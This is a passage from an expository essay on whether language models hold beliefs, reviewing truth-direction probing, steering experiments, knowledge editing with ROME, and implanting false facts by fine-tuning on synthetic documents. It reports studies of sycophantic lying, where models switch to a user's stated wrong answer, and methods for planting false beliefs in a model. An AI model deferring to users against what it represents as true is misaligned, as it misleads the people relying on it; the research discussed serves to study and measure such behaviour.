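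The proof does not show whether training would ever produce such probes, and a linear probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values, the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

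In a more realistic version, the prompt included Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was a good guide to how the text would continue, and it isn't surprising that the model tracked it. But this makes the result a bigger problem for anyone looking for beliefs, because a text predictor could be expected to have a state that tracks what the next speaker will say, and consistency can't distinguish that state from one that tracks what is true.

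The experiments also suggest that consistency contributes little even when CCS works. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS makes much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that simply finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS then assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge. Sometimes it is, but it can also be an irrelevant feature, such as whether the text contains the word "banana".

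### Two directions instead of one

Researchers made more progress by going back to labels and choosing their sentences carefully. Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, unambiguous statements in matching forms, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with negated versions and conjunctions of two statements. One of their probes was the difference of means, the very simple method behind the arrow in the toy example with Oslo. They reported truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, and they preferred the difference of means partly because steering along the direction it found had the largest effect on the model's output.

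Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then explained in 2024 why probes trained on plain sentences fail on negated ones. They found that truth varies along two directions. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the sides swap when the sentence is negated. With invented sizes of 1 for the general component and 2 for the polarity-sensitive one, four sentences come out like this:

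| Sentence | General | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The two components always agree in plain sentences, so training a probe on those alone does not favor the general one. A probe that uses both, as in the last column, gets the first two sentences right and the two negated ones wrong. If the sizes of the components were swapped, the sums would be +3, −3, +1 and −1, and the same probe would get all four right.

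Both situations occur in the same model, at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured the general and polarity-sensitive directions at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle of the network the general direction dominated. Consistent with this, probes trained on plain sentences about cities ranked almost every true negated sentence below the false ones between layers 4 and 10, but began to work in the middle layers.

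So Bürger and colleagues' two directions may be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence, before it forms a cleaner representation of truth. That is encouraging, because it suggests that the model computes something less tied to wording later on. But this can't fully explain the negation test results, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on the last few layers of an older model, where the general direction should have dominated if all models worked alike.

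These probes also have only two classes, so they must label a sentence as true or false even if it describes a town that doesn't exist or makes no claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore trained a probe with a third class, "neither true nor false". Their probe uses the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, not just the last. With only two classes, a probe can't distinguish sentences that a model represents as false from sentences that lack whatever the probe has detected in the true ones. That distinction matters for belief, since disbelieving a claim isn't the same as having no opinion about it. But the labels still describe the sentences rather than the model, so a sentence about an obscure village can be labelled true even if the model has no opinion about it.

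### How far a truth direction reaches

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on how uniform truth representations are, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as a fair test. Most report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

The strongest evidence for a general representation of truth comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected five kinds of statements: those true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by experience, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

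It also bears on Shanahan's comparison of Armstrong on the Moon with Frodo in the Shire. Ying and colleagues' fictional truths include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and a probe trained on facts about the world classifies it as true. Most people would also call it true, meaning true in the story. But the direction these probes find doesn't by itself distinguish what is true in the world from what is true in a story, and a believer has to keep track of that difference somehow.

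The same probes failed almost completely on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again after a user had claimed expertise and stated an answer, and picked out the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored around 0.55 on these cases. The probes transferred better in versions of the model without the later training that makes it a chatbot. For the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it.

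One could object that the probe did not necessarily fail to detect a falsehood here, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate may have changed its assessment. In that case the model isn't lying, and there is no lie for the probe to detect.

 

A single probe trained on all the kinds of sentence did well on each, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues take this to show that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of sentence fails to find it. They think a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for a single subject to ones that work for all. But the labels in the sycophancy data record whether the model gave up its first answer, so training on them may have added a detector of deference to a detector of truth.

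*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this kind of bundling. The researchers trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes trained on any of the three general knowledge sets also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. A probe trained on six sets didn't do well on the seventh. A probe trained on all seven did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, as one would expect if it combined seven detectors.

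They also found that most of the probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues have a good reply to this finding. Activations in their 70B model have 8,192 entries but vary appreciably in fewer than 100 independent directions, so two probes can differ greatly in ways that never affect how they classify a sentence. Once they corrected for this, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's sentences. The correction doesn't cast doubt on the failures of transfer, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

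Those failures are weaker evidence about belief than they seem, for a different reason. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake and believes the result, it should represent its wrong answer as true. A probe for correct answers has to separate that answer from the right ones, so it must rely on something other than what the model believes, such as signs that the problem was hard. Those signs may well differ between biology and algebra.

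Studies of ready-made sentences avoid this difficulty, but Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues object in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that artificial sentences are a poor guide to text that a model writes itself. Artificial sentences may also be too easy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, barely better than guessing, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about which of the longer-list sentences were true, but the direction that worked for the shorter lists barely detected it.

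Haller and colleagues made the sentences stranger rather than harder by adding typing errors, reordering the words the way Yoda speaks in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe for each change. Separation between true and false got worse in all ten models, and on one large benchmark it fell about as steeply for questions the model could answer correctly. Since the probes were trained on the altered sentences, the decline seems to come from the activations.

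Nearly all this evidence comes from models far smaller than the best current ones, and the results may depend on size or ability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it examined, but Haller and colleagues' largest model was their least robust. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also warns that such probes may measure something other than truth, since pretraining consists largely of imitating human text.

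### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards in one study. They trained linear probes, with controls, on both the main list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel components that carry out attention.

Mendozza and Søgaard's results are favourable on three of the standards. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth (accuracy), steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did (use), and training on varied data gave truth directions that held across subjects (uniformity). Coherence, which they tested with calibrated probes and by applying probes to other datasets, was only moderate in all the models. The results were particularly good for single attention heads. They conclude that language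 models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires a state to play only the basic functional role of a belief.

The moderate coherence is the most important of these findings. The probes in the negation test made errors on a sentence and its direct denial, whereas people's inconsistencies tend to involve claims they haven't compared. It is unclear how much of the remaining incoherence comes from the models and how much from the probes.

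The result on uniformity is weaker than it sounds if training on varied data can produce a combination of separate detectors. Steering doesn't rule out correlates either, because shifting a sentence's representation along a direction that tracked what people commonly believe would probably also change the model's behaviour.

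## Do truth representations guide what models do?

A probe can be very accurate even if the state it reads has no effect on what the model does. A belief normally affects what someone does, in combination with their aims. For example, Nadia takes her umbrella to lunch because she expects rain and wants to stay dry.

### Beliefs, aims and choices

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes this connection exact. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out the strength of a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later developed the idea. On the standard account, she picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by how likely she thinks that result is. So if a belief changes while her aims stay the same, we can calculate how her choice should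 change.

Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella prompt, in which someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, shows how this would work for a model. Suppose that staying dry is worth 10 points and carrying anything costs 1. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. With invented probabilities, the expected values are:

| Item | Chance of staying dry | Value | Chance after the push | Value after the push |
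|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.95 | 8.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Newspaper | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Apple | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The model should switch to the newspaper. If it recommended the apple, the push would probably have disrupted the computation instead of changing one belief. In another of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a shopper who wants to save money can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 player because it would now treat $75 as the lower price.

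A change of aims could also make the model stop recommending an umbrella, since someone who doesn't care about staying dry has no reason to carry one. To tell a changed aim from a changed belief, researchers could ask the model what to take if you want to get soaked. A model that still believed umbrellas keep people dry would advise leaving the umbrella at home, while a model that had lost the belief would have no reason to.

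### Swapping true for false

The first well-known interventions on truth representations date from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for the activations that affected the model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with the label left blank. They also ran a copy of the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model towards TRUE. As expected, activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, had an effect. Activations around the full stop at the end of the statement also had an effect, which suggested that the model represented the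 truth or falsity of the whole statement there.

They then changed that verdict directly. They found a truth direction using one set of sentences, such as statements about cities, and added it to the activations for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They measured success with the normalised indirect effect:

effect = (score of false statements after the push − their score before) ÷ (score of true statements − score of false statements before)

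Here the score is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If true statements averaged 0.8 and false ones −0.6, and the push raised the false ones to 0.5, the effect would be 1.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. For true statements, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction and used the mirror image of the formula. These are some of their results for LLaMA-2-13B:

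| Sentences used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction found using statements about cities reversed most of the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish. Probes trained with logistic regression, a standard method for linear probes, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference-of-means probe did, but pushing along the logistic regression directions had much less effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

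The large effect in the last row is more troubling, because Marks and Tegmark derived that direction from text with no factual content. They compared passages that ended in a likely word with passages that ended in an unlikely one. They suggest the effect may be large because true statements in the Spanish set were nearly always the more probable ones (the correlation was 0.95). Whatever the reason, getting an effect by pushing along a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

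In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed the full answers that models wrote by altering their activations. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The best probe classified 83.3% of answers correctly. They then selected the heads with the best probes and added *ασθ* to each one's output at every token the model wrote, where *θ* is the truth direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of activations along it, and *α* is the strength of the push. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA-7B itself, the best truth direction raised the score by about twelve points, compared with less than one for a random direction. Gains on three other question sets were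 between 1.5 and 5 points.

These results matter for honesty, but they are hard to describe as a change of belief. Li and colleagues applied the same push whatever the question was about, so they weren't changing a single belief while leaving the model's aims alone. They estimated that the activations distinguished true from false answers about 40 percentage points better than the model's own answers did. So the push may have made the model more likely to say what it already represented as true, which is closer to changing an aim than a belief. Stronger pushes also made it reply "I have no comment" more often, as a more cautious speaker would.

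Ying and colleagues tested whether general and specialised truth directions have different effects. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability Llama 8B gave to the right answer with the probability it gave to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the first probability to the second by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects were largest where the model already favoured the right answer, and they mostly changed its confidence without changing which answer it preferred.

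Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. Alternatively, they suggest, their general direction may have mixed factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it poorly suited to factual questions in particular. On either explanation, the direction that did best on uniformity did badly on use. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering, by contrast, reliably changed what models did, so the result may depend on how researchers find the direction and where they apply it. But high scores on each standard are weaker evidence of belief if they come from different directions.

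### From answers to decisions

Getting a model to answer TRUE instead of FALSE is weaker evidence of belief than getting it to change a plan that depends on the fact. Marks and Tegmark prompted the model to label statements, so the state they altered might represent only which label a statement should get in that task. A belief that Chicago is in Canada would also affect the model's advice about which currency to bring. After researchers edited a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location, the model did advise people to fly to Rome, but the researchers had changed what it associated with the tower, not a representation of any sentence as true.

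*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that an intervention can change a model's immediate output with little effect on its decision. Researchers swapped activations while a model was reasoning in writing, just before it mentioned one of the candidate answers. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. According to the paper, the swap was almost bound to affect the next word, because the activations just before a word must carry whatever the later layers need to produce it.

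Changing a truth representation can affect more than the next word. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved a model's representation of a premise along a truth direction and found evidence that this changed where a related sentence fell along the same direction. This is evidence of an effect on another truth judgment, but not on a choice.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses whether to answer a question or decline. They gave Gemma 3 27B difficult factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. To find a confidence direction, they subtracted the average activation on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction shouldn't just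 separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and steering towards low confidence had the opposite effect.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether steering had changed the model's confidence or its policy, meaning how confident it had to be before answering. This is close to the distinction between changing a belief and changing an aim. Using a statistical analysis, they found that steering mainly changed confidence, shifting it from the abstention option to the real answers.

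That result is the closest match here to what Ramsey's picture predicts, but the way the direction was built weakens the evidence. It was built by ranking questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent an inclination to abstain. Pushing against that inclination would reduce abstention even if the model became no surer of any fact. The state also concerns how good the model's own answer is, and a model could be confident in an answer without having a separate state that marks a particular sentence as true.

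All steering experiments face a further difficulty. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an intervention can produce the expected answer through later computation that doesn't occur when the model gives that answer normally, and researchers can't observe whether this has happened in a real model. Similarly, a tap below the kneecap makes a leg kick, but through a reflex that people don't use to kick a ball. A successful intervention therefore shows that a state *can* control an output, but not that it usually does.

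### Sixteen answers from one number

Researchers can also start from behaviour and ask whether a model's choices fit together as a believer's would. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do this without looking inside the model at all. They chose three subjects in which a model has to act without knowing a fact:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judging by a short medical profile;
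- whether a given player is secretly a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, judging by a transcript;
- whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

The researchers asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case, with 500 cases per subject. Three questions were about how likely the fact was, with one answered as a number, one as a range and one in words. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

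Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt might ask the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A third describes missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three. In the bet, for example, a 20% chance of gaining 4 points balances an 80% chance of losing 1. In the other three sets, the switch should come at 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

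Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They read *z* as the model's degree of belief in the fact; whether it amounts to a credence is a further question. For a decision, the probability *p* of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

Each question has its own *a* and *b*, and *b* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If *b* = 2 and *a* = 2.77, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. At *z* = 0.1 it says yes about 16% of the time, and at *z* = 0.4 about 88%. A larger *b* would make the switch from no to yes sharper. For the question that asks for a numerical probability, the answers scatter around *z* itself.

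The test needs these restrictions because, if any relation between *z* and the answers were allowed, a single number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour. Wilder argues more generally in a separate essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Sufficiently strange beliefs and desires could explain anything the system did, so talk of belief is useful only if the behaviour follows from the belief in a way that makes sense.

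Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* on one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the answers to some of the questions and predicted the rest. In one test they predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood questions, and in another they predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

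Weaker models were much less predictable, and the wording of a question affected them more. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, although Smolin and Wilder note that someone who dislikes risk might do the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models they tested, switched close to the instructed probabilities in all three versions. The strongest models also passed a harder test, in which the researchers fitted the equation without one subject and one type of question, then predicted decisions on that type of question in that subject.

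The results might arise simply because all 16 questions about a patient come with the same profile. That alone would make the answers agree to some extent, even if the model worked out each one separately. Smolin and Wilder's last experiment bears on this. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about 30 cases in each subject, five times per case. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five separate times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

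They then generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. So the profile doesn't explain all of the agreement. While reasoning, a model reaches a view that it might not have reached another time, and its decisions tend to follow that view. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, which suggests that separate runs of one model start from similar views.

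For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about problems of this sort. But it doesn't show that the behaviour comes from the states that probes detect. Smolin and Wilder did not measure activations, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state. Their *z* summarises a pattern in the answers, which many mechanisms could produce. The questions also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model might write down an estimate of 15%, read it back and apply the rule in the prompt. The number guiding the decision would then be in the text, and a probe trained on statements about cities might detect something other than that number.

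Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose *z* for a patient is 0.07, and researchers steer the model's representation of "this patient has kidney disease" enough that *z* should rise to 0.25. The model should then switch from no to yes at the 10% and 20% thresholds, but still say yes at 5% and no at 33.3%. An intervention that only made the model more likely to say yes could also change the answer at 33.3%. Because the prompts fix the aims, this pattern would be much clearer evidence than a flipped TRUE answer that the researchers had changed something that works like a belief. It wouldn't rule out every other attitude, because people also act on premises they accept without believing.

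### Superficial belief

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, reach a more modest conclusion from a similar method. They asked eight versions of four models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. Each option was better in some respect, so every choice required a trade-off. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

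Freedman and Toni estimated each attribute's weight from the choices. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and the drugs are otherwise equal. If drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, it gains 1.5 points and loses 2. Its net score is −0.5, so the model will probably choose drug B because it is safer.

These weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the model named the attribute with the largest calculated influence only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes had similar influence, and disagreement fell to 11% when the leading attribute was well ahead. The calculated influences were still a better guide to what affected the choice. In 314 cases where the two attributes differed, removing the one with the largest calculated influence from the prompt changed the model's choice 59.2%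 of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named.

Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on outward patterns rather than a system's internals. They claim only that the models behave as if they had local priorities, which shift somewhat when the prompt changes and which the models can only partly report.

This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, because the two studies measure different things. Smolin and Wilder's prompts fixed the payoffs and left the fact uncertain, so the number they inferred measures belief rather than preference. Freedman and Toni's prompts stated the facts about each drug and left the model to weigh them. The stated objective was to do the most for patients in the long run. A heavy weight on safety could reflect a belief that safety best serves that objective, or a preference for safety that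 has little to do with it. Changing the objective to, say, the fastest possible recovery would help distinguish the two, since a weight that came from a belief about long-term results should change with the objective.

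## Do models draw the inferences that a belief should support?

Nadia's belief that it is raining can lead her to conclude more than that the scaffolding is slippery. Her sister has promised to cancel that evening's barbecue if it rains, so Nadia can also conclude that her evening is free. Rain has no particular connection to free evenings, but she can draw this conclusion by combining her beliefs about the rain and the promise. Many philosophers think that a state that couldn't combine with others in this way wouldn't be a belief, however accurate it was.

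### Information that stays where it is

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. He contrasted them with subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

One of his examples comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. A viewer looks at two random patterns of black and white dots, one with each eye. The patterns are identical except that the experimenter has shifted a patch of one sideways, and to the viewer that patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. Her visual system must register the shift, but the only belief she gets from it is that some dots look nearer. If she learned of the same shift from an instrument, she could also infer that the equipment works, or that she has won a bet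 about the shift.

Stich's other main example is grammar. Suppose English speakers judge whether sentences are grammatical using stored rules they have never heard of. A speaker learns that if one of these rules is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although a linguist who believed the rule would.

Stich thought that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are also open to consciousness, so people can normally report them. But someone might be able to report a state without being disposed to draw inferences from it. A post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines a person who is disposed to judge that the grammatical rule holds and who accepts the conditional about Chomsky, but who isn't disposed to draw the conclusion. Similarly, a language model could be able to state a great many facts when asked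 but unable to use them in any other way.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that the visual system makes inferences, that only beliefs take part in inferences, and that the early states of vision must therefore be beliefs. Stich replied that inference may well extend below the level of belief. Whatever we call a state, the test is how widely it connects with others. Schouten and colleagues found one such connection when they moved a premise along a truth direction and a related sentence moved too, but by Stich's standard a belief needs a vast number of them.

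In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Paris is in France and that Rome is old must also be able to think that Rome is in France and that Paris is old. This requires thoughts to have parts that a thinker can recombine, but a probe's output is a single score for a whole sentence. If a model meets Evans's requirement, it must do so by combining its representations of Paris, France and the relation of being in a place, with the truth representation marking the combination as true.

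Both requirements are best read as matters of degree, because people often miss obvious consequences of their beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states people put into words meet such criteria imperfectly.

### Facts that a network can state but not use

A truth representation could perfectly separate true statements about cities from false ones, and determine the model's answer when a user asks whether one is true, while the layers that produce travel advice never use it. The representation would then be accurate but still isolated in Stich's sense.

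Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show how something close to this can arise. They trained small eight-layer networks from scratch on invented facts. Put into English, two such facts might be "A's father is B" and "B's teacher is C", and a two-step question might be "Who is the teacher of A's father?" The networks learned all the individual facts but practised two-step questions on only some of them. The researchers then gave the networks new two-step questions to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

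| Fact needed for the first step | Fact needed for the second step | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect, after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Partial improvement, later still |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

So the network could name B's teacher when asked directly, but couldn't use that fact to answer a two-step question. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to how the network's layers split the task. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-step question, the lower layers find B, and the upper layers then have to look up B's teacher, which they have never learned to do for unpractised facts. When they made the network run through the same layers twice, it could answer all four kinds of question.

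The network therefore lacked access to the fact at the right stage, although it had the fact all along. Writing out the intermediate step should also help, because once the text includes "A's father is B", the model only has to answer an ordinary question about B.

These networks are tiny, so they show that isolation can happen but not how common it is in the best current models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to take several reasoning steps without writing them down, but only with a lot of training data. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model that answers correctly might have gone through the steps internally, or it might have stored the combined relation and recalled who taught A's father without inferring it.

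### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can also change one fact in a model and see what else changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They treat part of a middle layer as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers called the key. The layer's weights turn the key into a second list, the value, which carries what the model has stored about the subject. Their method, ROME, changes the weights so that the tower's key produces a value that leads to "Rome".

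Suppose, to simplify, that the value is one number, with 1 leading to "Paris" and −1 to "Rome". If **w** is the list of weights, **k** the tower's key and *v* the value we want, the smallest change that works is

new **w** = **w** + (*v* − **w**·**k**) **k** / (**k**·**k**)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With **w** = (1, 1), **k** = (1, 0) and *v* = −1, the new weights are (−1, 1). With some invented keys, the edit has these effects:

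| Words in the prompt | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| The Louvre | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| The tower built for the 1889 World's Fair | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

After a language model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it also becomes more likely to place the Louvre there, although the edit gives no reason to. Yet it still places the tower in Paris if the prompt describes the tower instead of naming it. The edit spreads to prompts that produce a similar key, the internal vector the model uses to look up a stored fact, and these needn't be the prompts whose answers should logically change.

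The real method includes a correction that limits damage to other keys, and it did well on Meng and colleagues' tests. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. The edits also changed some related answers. Meng and colleagues report that an edited model suggested places in Rome when asked about sights near the Eiffel Tower. When they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister.

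Other consequences didn't follow. Meng and colleagues note that the edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports more cases, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about a tower in Rome produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still gave her mother tongue as French if the prompt identified her by one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from didn't change the model's answers about "fromage", though it did change its answers about some particular cheeses.

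In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should now have Prince as a sibling, and the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should have a new brother too. Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy after editing the weights was between 38% and 66%. The models nearly always applied an edit to a person's other names, but on GPT-2 all three editing methods scored below 40% on questions that combined the new fact with another one. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues (2023) in which performance fell as the number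 of steps grew.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the best predictor of whether an edit will reach a related fact is how similar the two facts' gradients are, that is, how far learning either fact would change the same weights in the same way. This result fits the lookup picture.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without editing the weights. This beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA. But an instruction to imagine something invites a model to suppose it rather than believe it, so drawing a wide range of inferences from a premise isn't enough to show that a model believes it.

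I doubt we can learn much about unedited facts from the failed edits. ROME changes one stored fact and leaves in place everything else the model has learned about Paris. A person whose memory had been edited the same way would contradict herself too. It also isn't obvious what the model should infer if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because the tower could have been moved there or built there. A fairer test would teach the model a false claim along with enough background to make sense of it.

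### Implanting a fact with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts. For each, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and had a language model turn it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried an editing method newer than ROME and the most convincing prompts they could find.

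They wanted to know how deeply the model believed each fact, which they broke down into generality, robustness and internal representation.

**Generality** is whether the model uses an implanted fact where it is only indirectly relevant. One implanted falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the implanted falsehood or the truth. Fine-tuned models used the implanted facts widely, except for the most absurd ones, and so did prompted models, but edited models mostly didn't.

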